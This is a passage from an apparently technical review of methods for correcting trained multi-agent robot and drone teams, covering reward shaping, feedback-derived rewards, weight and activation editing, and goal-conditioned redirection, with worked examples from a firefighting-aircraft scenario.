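The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the set of equilibria, but not which one the team reaches. In the earlier example with two fires, the team could settle on either 10 or 4. A potential that rises near the large fire could steer the learners to 10, and one that rises near the small fire could steer them to 4, even though both shaped games have the same equilibria as the original. For a simple learner that keeps a table of values, Wiewiora showed in 2003 that shaping with a potential is equivalent to using that potential as the initial guess. Learning is faster when the guess is good, but a bad guess can lead the team to the worse equilibrium.

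Whether shaping speeds up learning is therefore an empirical question. Abboud and Gal compared their learned reward with a potential based on distance to the target and with no shaping, using teams of 8, 16 and 32 agents and ten training runs per setting. When the environment gave rewards only every 20 steps, their learned reward generally did best, especially in the larger teams. When rewards arrived at every step, it had no advantage. The distance potential preserved the equilibria, but agents often learned less with it than with the learned reward. Bahrpeyma cites experiments from 2023 in which potential-based shaping substantially reduced performance.

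A potential that is not zero at the end of an episode can also change which behaviour earns the most. Suppose the aircraft in the example could also end its flight by landing at an airstrip one step from the start, for no reward. If the designer gives the airstrip a potential of 12, landing there earns 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, more than the 9 for reaching the fire. The flight is then over, so no later step cancels this gain. With a final potential of zero, landing earns nothing and the fire is the better choice again.

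The γ in the shaping term must also match the one the agents learn with. In the halfway example, shaping with 1.0 and learning with 0.9 would leave a profit of 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5 on each round trip. Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, used 1.0 for shaping and 0.95 for learning in most of their experiments with a simulated factory, and found that the mismatch made almost no difference there. They also point out that learners built on deep networks have no proof of reaching an optimal policy. The theorem describes the game and doesn't guarantee that a neural network will find one of its equilibria. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that adding a constant to every potential, which in theory should not matter, noticeably affected learning with deep networks.

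The most important limit of potential-based shaping is that it can't correct a team whose reward is wrong, because a potential leaves the best policies unchanged. If the original reward favours fighting a large forest fire over a small one beside a school, no potential will make the school the better choice. The method suits a team that has the right reward but is learning slowly or badly.

Safety corrections, by contrast, often need to change which policy is best. Ritz and colleagues simulated a factory where agents are supposed to freeze when an emergency signal sounds. Ignoring the signal lets an agent finish its work sooner, so that is the best policy for output alone. They added a penalty of 1 for each violation, equal to the reward for completing one task, and smaller penalties for collisions and for leaving the marked paths. The theorem's protection does not extend to such penalties,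 and someone has to choose their size. In the firefighting case, a collision penalty that is too small leaves dangerous passes worth making, and one that is too large can teach an aircraft to stay on the ground.

### Turning comments into rewards

Many people who can't write a potential function can still watch a team and say what is going wrong. *M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses their feedback during training. The agents train for 5,000 episodes, then pause while a person watches a video of them and comments. This cycle repeats up to five times.

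A language model, GPT-4o, splits each comment into instructions for particular agents or for the whole team. For each instruction, it picks a template from a fixed list and fills in the details. A template might, for example, reward an agent for being close to something, taking a certain action or bringing an object into a certain state. If someone says the red chef should get the onion, the red chef's new reward at each step is minus its distance from the onion.

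The program adds the new reward to a pool that starts with the original task reward, and the agents train on a weighted sum of the pool. Each new comment's reward starts with a weight of one divided by the size of the pool. Older weights shrink, and the program rescales all the weights to add up to one. After the next round of training, the program checks how well the agents do on the original task. It raises the latest reward's weight slightly if they improved and lowers it by the same amount if they didn't, down to a minimum of zero.

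The main tests used Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where three chefs must chop vegetables, combine them on a plate and deliver the salad. Each chef sees only the squares around it. A correct salad earns 200 points, which makes up most of the score. Wang and colleagues trained the team three times in every experiment, with a different random seed each time. In a kitchen divided by a counter, with a three-vegetable salad, the average return was 45.3 when comments became rewards without parsing. It rose to 68.7 when the language model parsed them, and to 102.7 when the weights also responded to performance. With comments given only once, at the start, it was 43.1. On most measures, the full method also did better than standard ways of training the team in simulated five-a-side football.

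The same paper also gives M3HF a score of 164.8 on the same salad and kitchen, after fewer than half the training rounds, and doesn't explain why this differs from 102.7. The discrepancy makes it hard to tell how much the human comments improve on a simple handwritten reward. Rewarding a chef for picking up or chopping any ingredient led to a score of 94.9 by the end of training, compared with 27.4 for the method without any extra reward. The comments improve on that bonus only a little if M3HF's score is 102.7, but a lot if it is 164.8. Two other handwritten rewards reached only about 34, so the comments may be most useful when nobody knows in advance which bonus will work.

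Wang and colleagues also simulated useless feedback by telling the agents in every round that they had done well and had nothing to improve, even when they were coordinating badly. The team finished slightly below the baseline that used no feedback. This suggests that an inattentive commentator does little harm, but the test was mild because the comments contained no instructions. A confident wrong instruction, such as telling all three chefs to fetch the same onion, could do more damage.

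### Does the feedback carry a guarantee?

The theorem doesn't apply to the distance reward, which resembles a potential, because the agent receives the reward itself at every step instead of the change from one step to the next. Suppose an aircraft is told to stay near the southern fire, and the program turns this comment into a penalty of 0.1 per kilometre from the fire at each step. To refill its tanks, the aircraft must fly to a lake 10 km away and back at 1 km a step. The distances at each step add up to 100 km, so the aircraft loses 10 points on the trip, ignoring discounting, which is the value of a fire in the earlier example. It might do better by circling over the fire with empty tanks. Using minus the distance as a potential would remove this problem, because the aircraft would regain on the return flight the points it lost on the way out.

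The weights create a second difficulty, because the original task reward is the oldest in the pool and the oldest weights shrink fastest. With a shrinking factor of 0.9, and ignoring the adjustments for performance, its share falls from 100% to 64% after one comment, 44% after two and 31% after three. In a safety-critical task, the original reward would probably include the penalty for collisions, so that penalty would lose influence too.

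Wang and colleagues use their own guarantee instead of the theorem. They state that performance on the original task improves by at least the total gain from helpful comments, minus a constant that doesn't grow with the number of comments. If so, a run of bad advice would do only limited harm.

The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, which is usually true, and that the program measures each change in performance accurately, which takes many test episodes. It also assumes that learning comes close to the best policy for any fixed reward. Deep multi-agent learning does not guarantee this, and if it did, the sparse original reward would cause much less trouble.

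Two steps in the argument are weaker still. The program reduces a bad comment's weight only slightly, but the proof treats the comment's influence as largely gone. The proof also measures each gain from the last good point, not from the previous round. Suppose performance falls from 100 to 60 after a bad comment, then rises to 90 after a good one. The good comment has gained 30, but the team is still 10 below where it started. If the pattern continues, the losses build up and eventually exceed any constant bound.

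The constant is also very large because it includes a factor of 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 for the γ of 0.99 in the Overcooked tests. With 200 points for a salad, the formula allows a loss of several thousand points, while a successful episode earns little more than 200. The experiment with useless comments is better evidence that M3HF tolerates poor advice.

### Rules written in words

Some of the same researchers have used language to limit agents' behaviour. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Wang, Fang and colleagues start from rules such as "avoid collisions and stay out of the blue circles". Their method, SMALL, turns each rule into a separate safety cost, like those Kushwaha and colleagues describe.

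One language model shortens the rule to a clear sentence. A second model, an encoder, converts both that sentence and a written description of what each agent observes into lists of numbers. The closer the two lists are, the more relevant the rule is to the agent's situation. A third, small language model outputs yes or no to whether the agent is breaking the rule. If the output is no, the cost is zero; otherwise, it depends on how relevant the rule is. The agents then learn to maximise J_r − λJ_c, where J_r is the expected return from the task, J_c is the expected total cost, and λ sets how much reward they should give up to avoid one unit of cost.

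SMALL was tested in three simulated settings: a grid with hazards, robots moving among obstacles, and a motorway with rules from the UK Highway Code. The figures below are averages over three training runs on one task, in which two four-legged robots head for their targets. The cost in the table counts real violations, which the agents never see during training.

| Version | Task reward | Violation cost |
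|---|---|---|
| Standard training, without the learned cost | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| SMALL | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| SMALL with random numbers in place of the rule | 13.9 | 34.5 |
| SMALL without the yes-or-no check | 5.1 | 4.8 |

SMALL cut violations by about three-quarters. It also lost about 7% of the reward, but that loss was well within the variation between runs. On the motorway the loss was larger, about 10–15% for some rules. Replacing the rule with random numbers made the robots less safe than standard training did, so the meaning of the rule mattered. Without the yes-or-no check, the robots treated every relevant situation as a violation and became too cautious to do the task well.

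The comparison favoured SMALL because the standard methods received the encoded rule as an input but were not trained to obey it. The results show that a cost derived from language works, but they don't show that it works as well as one written by an expert. Wang and colleagues also state that SMALL gives no formal guarantee, and violations never fell to zero. If the small model fails to detect some kind of violation, the agents are not penalised for it and could learn to commit it more often. A limit that must hold on every flight still needs a safety filter.

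### Feedback that goes out of date

M3HF and SMALL turn what people say into a reward or a cost. In other systems, people score each step and the score is added directly to the reward, and some systems penalise whatever the agent was about to do when a human took over. Step-by-step scores work as a reward only if people judge the same action the same way throughout training, and MacGlashan and colleagues found in 2017 that they don't. According to Bahrpeyma, trainers tend to reward improvement over what the agent could already do, so they may stop praising an action they praised early on.

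Such feedback is closer to an advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. If an aircraft usually earns 6 from some position, an action that leads to 8 has an advantage of 2. Once the aircraft has learned to take that action every time, its usual return is 8 and the advantage is zero, so the trainer stops praising it. An agent that treats praise as reward will then value the action less, even though it is still good. In principle, the agent could earn more by getting worse and then improving again, which is another form of the halfway loop. MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH, avoids this by using the feedback to adjust the policy and leaving the reward unchanged.

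In a team, a trainer's feedback can also change because their opinion of one aircraft depends on what the others do. Flying south helps while no other aircraft covers the south, but wastes water once a second aircraft has learned to go there. The first aircraft may then lose its praise even though its own policy hasn't changed. Letting old comments fade, as M3HF does, makes sense for such feedback, but it would make more sense if the original reward kept its full weight.

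### The cost of retraining and testing

Every method here works through further training. In M3HF, each comment takes effect over 5,000 episodes of up to 200 steps, for a total of up to a million steps. If an aircraft chose an action every five seconds, a million steps would take about 58 days of continuous flying. A simulator can run much faster, but its accuracy limits the quality of the correction, and the correction still can't be applied to a team that is in the air.

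The new policy also needs new safety tests. Training adjusts the weights of the whole network, so a change meant to keep an aircraft near the southern fire may also affect how it lands or how it passes its teammates. Earlier test results describe the old weights. If engineers want to be 95% confident that fewer than one flight in a thousand ends in a crash, they need about 3,000 consecutive test flights without a crash after every retraining. M3HF's check between rounds can't replace these tests because it measures only the return on the original task.

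Aircraft that fly as a team have to be tested together after retraining, even if only one of them was retrained. The other policies are unchanged, but their earlier test results came from flights with a teammate that now behaves differently. Retraining the whole team lets the policies adapt to one another, but then every aircraft has a policy that the earlier tests didn't cover.

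## Can a trained policy be corrected by editing its weights or activations?

To correct one behavior without fully retraining a policy, an engineer might train it a little further, edit some of its weights, or edit its activations while the network runs. Most experiments with these methods have used a single simulated robot, though researchers have tested some activation edits on small teams of real drones.

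### Further training and forgetting

Fine-tuning means training an existing policy further on a new task or reward. It is usually faster than starting again from random weights, but the policy can lose skills it already had. This happens because the same weights produce its behaviour in many situations, and fine-tuning adjusts them to suit only the situations that come up during training.

Suppose the aircraft get larger water tanks, and the extra weight makes them fail at take-off. In the first rounds of fine-tuning, every flight ends near the runway. Take-off improves, but each adjustment also slightly changes how the aircraft would behave over a fire, and no flight gets far enough to reveal the damage. By the time the aircraft can take off again, they may no longer be able to aim a water drop.

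*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) showed that fine-tuning can erase skills a policy already has. In one attempt, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object around the wall. The starting policy could already do the last two steps. With plain fine-tuning, it lost those skills while still learning the first two, and did no better than a policy trained from scratch.

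The best remedy in their robot tests was a form of rehearsal. The program stores a sample of old situations and penalises the policy during fine-tuning if its action probabilities in those situations drift from their old values. With rehearsal, the arm completed all four steps in 80% of attempts. Penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for the old skills also helped, but less. For a team of aircraft, the stored situations would also have to include encounters between aircraft, or the team could lose its ability to pass safely while it learns to take off.

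Large policies seem to forget less. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved old skills better than training on examples of correct answers, in language tasks and simulated robot tasks. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when large pretrained robot policies learn one task after another by reinforcement learning. Removing any one of several parts of the method, including the large pretrained model, brought the forgetting back. A policy small enough to run on a lightweight drone lacks the protection that size seems to give. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats forgetting as a central failure, particularly when the new training covers a much narrower range of behaviour than the old.

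### Calculating a weight edit

A weight edit changes a policy's weights by direct calculation instead of further training. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. Suppose one output of a layer depends on two inputs, and the aircraft turns too late when those inputs are 1 and 2. An engineer can raise the output by 1 in that situation by adding 0.2 to the first weight and 0.4 to the second, since 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1. This is the smallest edit that works, measured by the sum of the squared weight changes.

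In general, if the row k lists the inputs and v lists the wanted changes in the outputs, the smallest weight change is ΔW = kᵀv/(k·k). To correct several situations at once, the engineer puts their inputs in the rows of a matrix K and the wanted changes in the rows of V. The formula becomes

ΔW = Kᵀ(KKᵀ + λI)⁻¹V,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small number that gives up a little accuracy to keep the change small. Researchers call this a closed-form edit because a computer can work it out directly, without trial and error.

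The formula limits the change to the weights, but not the change in behaviour elsewhere. In the example, the edit leaves the output unchanged for inputs of 2 and −1, because 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.4 = 0. For inputs of 1 and 1, it raises the output by 0.6, whether or not the aircraft should turn earlier in that situation. The edit has a larger effect on situations that the network represents more like the corrected one.

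### Writing an instruction into a robot arm

In *Distilling Instructions into Weights*, Abbas and Seraj (2026) applied this kind of edit to π0.5, a policy with about 3.35 billion weights. The policy controlled a simulated robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. When told to put "the cube then the banana in the bowl", the arm usually picked up the cube and dropped it well short of the bowl.

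Abbas and Seraj replayed 21 of these early drops, changing only the wording and keeping the images and the arm's position fixed. Renaming the cube made no difference, but putting "in the bowl" directly after the cube prevented at least 18 drops. The policy could carry the cube, but it treated the bowl as the destination only for the banana. Abbas and Seraj recorded how the layers in the language part of the network responded to both wordings, then solved for a weight change that would make the original wording produce the same responses as the clearer one.

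The edit raised the number of successes from 27 to 106 on 128 starting positions that were not used to build it. It turned 81 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures. A random change of the same size did not help. The policy succeeded in 9 of 64 attempts with the random change, compared with 13 when unedited.

The edit changed 13.4% of the network's stored values, or about 450 million numbers. A more compact version can be stored using only 0.16% as many numbers as the network, but applying it still changes 7.4% of the network's values. This version raised successes from 19 to 102 out of 128. Much smaller edits may be possible in some policies. Abbas and Seraj cite a report by Guo and Xie that changing just four weights raised successes from 28 to 82 out of 92 in a policy already fine-tuned for its task.

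The location of the edit also mattered. Abbas and Seraj built equivalent edits in parts of the network closer to the motors and compared them with the edit in the language part on 64 new starts. The unedited policy succeeded 5 times. The edit in the language part succeeded 55 times, an edit in the part that plans movements succeeded 20 times, and the simplest edit to the final layer never succeeded. At that layer, the correction for holding on to the cube also applied while the arm was approaching the banana, so the gripper often closed before the arm reached anything. This is the same kind of spillover as with inputs of 1 and 1 above.

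Editing did not fix other faults. The arm scored 21 out of 64 with each of three edits meant to stop it from confusing a yellow block with a similar-looking cube, compared with 28 without an edit. Ten edits for picking up a flat box produced no successes. In a stacking task, an edit reduced the number of times the gripper closed on empty air from 73 to 5, but successes rose only from 35 to 39 out of 64, well within the variation between runs. The arm still couldn't place the third cube precisely.

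Abbas and Seraj conclude that editing works when the network already does the right thing for some other input, and that otherwise the network needs training. This condition also limits the method's usefulness, because an operator who can reword the command doesn't need the edit. The unedited policy succeeded in 57 of 64 attempts with the clearer instruction, compared with 50 for the edited policy with the original one.

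### Policies that people can read

People can read and change some policies without matrix algebra. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether a pot is full, with an action at the end of each branch. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train trees that cook alongside a person in a simulated kitchen. After the program removed redundant questions, the trees had only two or three endings. Between games, people could change the questions, the actions and their probabilities, and extend a tree to as many as sixteen endings.

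Fifty people, ten in each of five groups, played four games in each of two kitchens. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who could edit the tree did better than those who could only look at it. In the other kitchen, where a barrier forced the players to cooperate, editing gave no significant advantage, and a neural network that nobody could read or edit beat every kind of tree. Seeing the tree without being able to edit it did not improve scores in either kitchen.

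The trees also started out weaker. In the optional-cooperation kitchen, with a simulated partner, the trained tree scored 171, compared with 295 for the neural network. Two hand-written programs that shared ingredients scored 408, and no group of people came close. Participants who already knew about decision trees improved more over the four games, so this kind of editing may suit engineers better than other operators.

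In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) made a policy easier to edit by letting people describe changes in ordinary sentences. Thirteen people who were not experts in reinforcement learning watched a bot play a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* and asked why it had or hadn't taken an action. They then filled in a template with the important features of the situation, a better action and a goal. The bot practised briefly in that situation, and the program overwrote its policy in every state with the same features. Computing each such patch took about 5 to 30 seconds. The approach depends on people choosing the right features, because a patch that leaves one out will also apply in situations where the old action was better.

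*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) splits the policy into two trees: one infers what a teammate is doing, and the other chooses the agent's action. An engineer could therefore correct a mistaken inference about a teammate without editing the tree that chooses actions.

### One edit for the whole team

These experiments provide little evidence about whether edited agents would still coordinate with one another, because none involved editing a team of learned agents. The robot arm worked alone, and the kitchen had one learned agent and one person.

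If the agents all run copies of one network, an engineer can change all of them at once by editing the network and loading the new version everywhere. This could be an advantage in the passing game, because aircraft that all switch from right to left still pass safely.

The advantage depends on the edit working nearly every time. If the edit makes each aircraft go left with probability p, independently of the other, the two choose different sides with probability 2p(1 − p), and the expected payoff is 10 − 220p(1 − p). When p is 0.83, the arm's success rate after the edit, the payoff is −21. It becomes positive only when p rises above about 0.95.

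A shared edit also spreads any mistake to the whole team, leaving no aircraft with the old policy to compensate. Loading the edit onto one aircraft first would limit the damage, but that aircraft's policy would no longer match the others'.

### Overwriting signals that have names

Researchers have tested activation edits on teams more than weight edits. Activation edits are easiest to direct when people know what the activations represent. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained teams of robots to defend a goal in a game of tag. Their network must estimate five named quantities before it chooses an action: whether an opponent is within range, which one to chase, what strategy the attackers are using, and each opponent's direction and distance. A person who notices a wrong estimate can overwrite it, and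 the rest of the network uses the corrected value.

Zabounidis and colleagues trained the policy in simulation and then ran it on real robots, two on each side. Many of the policy's estimates were wrong in the real world, and the defenders won 25% of 20 games. When a program standing in for an expert corrected every estimate at every step, the defenders won 95%.

Partial corrections were less reliable. Correcting only direction and distance gave a win rate of 80%, but correcting range and target as well reduced it to 60%. Zabounidis and colleagues found that the additional corrections worsened the network's estimates of the attackers' strategy. In a separate simulated test, forcing both defenders to chase the same opponent also reduced their win rate, even though each could still chase competently. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) uses this kind of overwriting to test whether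 a team has learned to coordinate or contains "lazy" agents.

### Making drones react sooner

In *Latent Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025) worked with a quadrotor policy whose internal signals have no names. Each quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, runs its own copy of the policy, which takes in the drone's motion and goal, the relative positions and speeds of its two nearest neighbours, and the distances to nearby obstacles. The network combines these into 30 internal signals and then sets the thrust of each rotor.

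To build the edit, Das and colleagues recorded the signals during simulated flights. They labelled a moment unsafe if a collision followed within 250 steps, and trained a small network to recognise such moments from the signals. They trained a second small network only on the periods before collisions. It takes the last few sets of signals and predicts the signals 10 steps later if the drone continues towards a crash.

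During flight, the first network checks the signals at each step. While it detects no danger, the policy runs as usual. After a few consecutive warnings, the second network replaces the signals about neighbours and obstacles with its prediction. The policy then responds as if the collision were 10 steps closer, so the drone starts to avoid it sooner.

Das and colleagues tested Latent Activation Editing (LAE) with eight drones in a simulated room, on 2,600 layouts where the unedited policy had at least one collision. Collisions fell from 5,623 to 583, and 2,175 of the layouts no longer had any. The fraction of drones that reached their goals without colliding rose from 0.58 to 0.64. The improvement persisted when they added random noise and repeated the test ten times.

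The success rate rose much less than the number of collisions fell. Of the 20,800 drone flights in the 2,600 layouts, 36% were still unsuccessful with the edit. The remaining 583 collisions involved at most 1,166 drones, or about 6% of the total. At least 30% of the drones therefore avoided collisions but did not reach their goals. For a firefighting team, an aircraft that never reaches the fire is safer than one that crashes, but it cannot help put the fire out.

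The test may also overstate the edit's benefit. Since the unedited policy crashed on every layout, the results don't show how often the edit causes a crash on a layout that used to be safe. Das and colleagues expect this to be rare because the danger detector is 99.3% accurate on safe flights. They also seem to have chosen the settings using the same 2,600 layouts, so the improvement could be smaller on new ones.

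### Why some edits made the drones crash

Small changes to the design had a large effect:

| Version of the edit | Collisions on the 2,600 layouts |
|---|---|
| No edit | 5,623 |
| Neighbour and obstacle signals, 10 steps ahead | 583 |
| The same signals, taken from stored examples instead of a prediction | 2,678 |
| The drone's own-motion signals replaced as well | 67,951 |
| Neighbour and obstacle signals, 30 steps ahead | 60,547 |

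Replacing the own-motion signals, which help the drone control its flight, caused about twelve times as many collisions as making no edit. Suppose a simple controller removes half of the tilt it measures at each step, and an edit adds a false 10 degrees to the measurement. A level drone will tilt 5 degrees in the opposite direction, then 7.5, then 8.75, and eventually settle at 10. The energy measure e² rises from 0 to 100 instead of falling. A tilted quadrotor accelerates sideways, so the drone drifts towards whatever is beside it.

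The actual signals are more complicated than a single tilt measurement, but the danger is similar. Editing the signals about obstacles changes where the drone tries to go, while editing the signals about its own motion can also break the feedback that keeps it under control.

But leaving the own-motion signals alone does not guarantee dynamic stability. Editing with predictions 30 steps ahead caused nearly eleven times as many collisions as making no edit. Das and colleagues think that such distant predictions differ from the signals the policy normally produces, so the network has not learned to respond sensibly to them. Labelling only the last 50 steps before a collision as unsafe, instead of the last 250, meant that the edit often started too late, and 1,124 collisions remained.

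Das and colleagues also installed the edit on Crazyflie drones, which have very limited computing power. The two added networks have fewer than 10,000 weights in total and take less than a millisecond per step. In two tests, four drones crossed a room with cylindrical obstacles, starting from two sides in one test and from all four in the other. Drones running the unedited policy hit obstacles in both tests, while those with the edit all reached their goals. The method can therefore run on real hardware, but a few demonstrations aren't enough to estimate a collision rate. The drones also had the obstacles' positions in advance, which aircraft over a fire often would not have.

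### Steering with a second policy

Closed-loop affine activation editing (CLAE), the successor to LAE, can change other behaviours besides collision avoidance. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the policy's internal signals as a set of features, only some of which are active at any moment. They then look for features whose values vary with the behaviour they want to change, such as speed.

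A small steering policy learns by reinforcement learning to adjust those features at every step. If l is a feature's value, the edited value is

l′ = m·l + c,

where the steering policy chooses m between 0.5 and 10 and c between −0.1 and 0.1. For example, with m at 3 and c at 0.05, a feature with the value 0.2 becomes 0.65. The autoencoder converts the edited features back into ordinary signals, and the rest of the frozen network turns them into rotor thrusts. The edit is "closed-loop" because the steering policy takes account of what the drones are doing and keeps adjusting m and c.

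Das and colleagues tested CLAE in simulation on three tasks, each with eight drones and 1,000 layouts. In every task, the drones had to reach their goals without colliding. In the first, each drone also had to follow a planned speed in each direction. In the second, two groups of four had to fly in squares with half-metre sides. In the third, the drones had to avoid surveillance cameras, which were not in their original training.

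The experiments compared CLAE with several alternatives. "Residual actions" leaves the internal signals unchanged and learns a correction to the rotor thrusts. "Fixed steering" shifts the signals by a constant amount in one direction. A third method calculates a different shift for each situation, using a simple formula fitted in advance. The experiments also tested versions of CLAE that use only multiplication or only addition. Speed error is in metres per second, and formation error is the average relative error in the distances between drones.

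| Method | Speed error | Flights without a collision | Drones reaching goal | Formation error | Flights without a collision | Drones reaching goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.322 | 99.0% | 88.8% | 0.280 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Residual actions | 0.269 | 87.7% | 0.1% | 0.247 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| Fixed steering | 0.305 | 99.0% | 88.2% | 0.466 | 22.3% | 0% |
| Shift from a fitted formula | 0.294 | 99.0% | 83.6% | 0.315 | 95.8% | 97.2% |
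| Multiplication only | 0.318 | 98.8% | 86.1% | 0.276 | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Addition only | 0.129 | 80.6% | 85.7% | 0.096 | 76.4% | 81.4% |
| CLAE | 0.085 | 98.7% | 89.9% | 0.086 | 98.5% | 99.4% |

CLAE reduced speed error by about three-quarters and formation error by more than two-thirds, with little change in the share of drones reaching their goals. Fixed steering worked particularly badly for formations, unsurprisingly, since a drone may need to move left or right depending on where its teammates are, and a constant shift can't do both.

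The residual method almost never reached the goal in the speed task. The reward covered speed errors and crashes but not reaching the goal, so training did not directly reinforce goal-seeking. CLAE used the same reward, but its edits still passed through the frozen layers that turn the drone's information into movement. This supports the idea that editing inside a network can retain more of its existing skills than correcting its output, although the comparison covers only one base policy.

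In the camera task, CLAE reduced the number of times cameras could see a drone from 3,597 to 1,151 per flight. The share of flights without a collision fell from 99.1% to 96.5%, and the share of drones reaching their goals fell from 92.4% to 91.2%. With addition only, sightings fell nearly as much, but only 45.8% of flights avoided a collision. In one layout where the cameras covered most of the room, CLAE reduced sightings to zero partly because some drones stopped short of their goals.

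The same study also provides evidence of forgetting in a team. Das and colleagues fine-tuned the drones' policy on the formation reward with the same amount of simulated experience as CLAE. The formation error fell only to 0.199, and the share of drones reaching their goals dropped from 99.7% to 89.0%. Performance had been better earlier in fine-tuning. They seem to have used plain fine-tuning without rehearsal, and rehearsal might have preserved more of the old skills.

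CLAE's results also complicate the lesson from LAE about own-motion signals. For the speed task, CLAE deliberately edited features that vary with a drone's velocity, yet collisions barely increased. Its steering policy was trained in the simulator on the effects of its edits, with a heavy penalty for crashes, whereas LAE's predictor was never trained on how its replacements would affect the flight.

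Limiting the size of the edits was not enough by itself. When Das and colleagues kept the same limits on m and c but chose values within them by a different method, every formation flight had a collision. When they edited all 30 signals directly instead of the selected features, only 12.7% of drones reached their goals. They also flew the formation task on four real Crazyflies without further training. The edited drones stayed close together around an obstacle that split up the unedited team, but this was again a demonstration and did not measure reliability. Das and colleagues give no formal guarantee of safety or stability.

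### Who does the editing?

Before a flight with either LAE or CLAE, people choose the behaviour to change, decide what counts as unsafe or write a reward, and set limits on the edits. On the real drones, the programs then run 100 times a second without an operator. Both methods are therefore ways to redesign a policy after training, although the edits happen during flight. An operator could switch an edit on or choose between steering policies prepared in advance, but the experiments didn't test this.

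One earlier method does let a person edit the signals live. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) recorded the activity of each unit in a trained network alongside the robot's movements. For each kind of movement, such as turning, they found the unit whose activity most closely matched the movement's pattern of frequencies. A person could then activate that unit to make the robot turn.

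Li and colleagues used this to make a simulated two-legged robot crouch and do a backflip, although it had been trained only to move forward. In a driving simulator, a person working with the policy completed 95% of drives through traffic more dangerous than the training traffic, with almost no safety violations. These results came three years before LAE, which Das and colleagues describe as the first activation edit on a learned robot policy. All of this work involves one agent at a time, and someone usually has to experiment to find how strongly to activate each unit. An operator with eight drones would also have to decide which ones to edit and predict how the others would respond.

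### Testing an edited policy

Switching on LAE or CLAE changes the drones' policy, even though the original weights stay the same. The new policy combines the original network with a second one that edits its signals. Safety evidence for the original network alone does not cover this combination, so engineers have to test the two networks together.

LAE makes testing somewhat easier because a drone behaves exactly as before until the edit begins, so tests can concentrate on real warnings and false alarms. Engineers still have to test the whole team together, as they would after retraining, including any combinations in which some drones have the edit switched off or carry an older version. CLAE has no such period of unchanged behaviour because it can change the signals at every step.

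Small tests of an edit can be misleading. Abbas and Seraj found that rerunning a policy with the same weights and starting conditions changed about a third of the outcomes. On one task, the unedited policy succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, but in only 8 when they repeated the test. They recommend comparing edited and unedited policies from the same starts, rerunning the unedited policy to measure the noise, and confirming any improvement on starts that weren't used to build the edit.

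With this much noise, they calculate that 64 pairs of attempts are enough to reliably detect a change of about 19 percentage points, and 256 pairs a change of about 10. By the same formula, detecting a change of one percentage point would take about 23,500 pairs. Changes this small can matter. With CLAE, flights with a collision rose from 5 to 15 per 1,000 in the formation task and from 9 to 35 in the camera task. A test that measured only formation error or camera sightings would have missed the increase.

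Engineers also need to test tasks that the edit was not supposed to affect. The robot-arm edit raised successes at picking up a pair of glasses from 22 to 44 out of 64. It also helped the arm put a cube to the left of a bowl, but not to the right of it. Abbas and Seraj had not predicted this pattern, and a harmful side effect could be just as hard to predict.

Switching the edit off needs its own tests because the original policy would resume from wherever the edited policy had left the team, which could be a square of drones half a metre apart.

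## Can an operator redirect a team by changing its goals?

Suppose the wind shifts, and an operator wants a team of aircraft to leave a forest fire and protect a school. If the aircraft's policy takes the team's goal as an input, the operator can redirect them by sending a different goal, without retraining the policy or editing its network.

Researchers write such a policy as π(a | o, z), where the instruction z can be a goal like the g described earlier, a set of priorities or a sentence. A simple policy might turn the aircraft by half the angle between its heading and its target. If the target is 40 degrees to the right, the aircraft turns 20 degrees right. If the operator picks a target 60 degrees to the left, it turns 30 degrees left. The rule "turn by half the angle" corresponds to the network's weights, which stay the same when the target changes.

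A network has to learn how its actions should depend on z. In reinforcement learning, the training program typically picks a new z for each flight, gives it to the aircraft and rewards them for carrying it out. This prepares the policy only for instructions like those in training. If every training target was within 10 km, the policy may behave badly when the operator picks one 25 km away. The network still produces an action, because it can compute an output for any number, and nothing warns the operator that the instruction is unlike those in training.

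A team can also receive a combination of orders it has never practised, even if it knows each order. For example, five aircraft can be assigned to four sectors in 4⁵ = 1,024 ways, and a team could have practised in every sector but encountered only a few hundred of these assignments. Changing the team's instructions still has an advantage over editing one aircraft's weights, because if the aircraft trained together on an instruction, their policies should work together when they follow it.

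### What an instruction can contain

The simplest instructions are target locations and roles. The operator can easily check them, and the designer can list the ones the team trained on.

An instruction can also set the balance between competing objectives. Suppose the training program picks a weight w between 0 and 1 for each flight, and the reward is w times the firefighting points minus (1 − w) times the risk points. If the policy also receives w as an input, the operator can change the balance in flight. The route can change abruptly as w changes. If a direct route scores 10 for firefighting and 4 for risk, and a detour scores 6 and 1, the direct route is better whenever w is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Lowering w from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore has no effect on the route, while lowering it further to 0.4 causes a switch to the detour.

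An operator can also divide the team into groups or describe the goal in plain language. Some policies take a sentence directly as z. In other systems, a language model translates the sentence into locations, roles or commands. In both cases, the operator uses language to direct an existing system, unlike methods that turn comments into rewards or let a language model override agents' actions during training.

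### Asking a person to regroup the team

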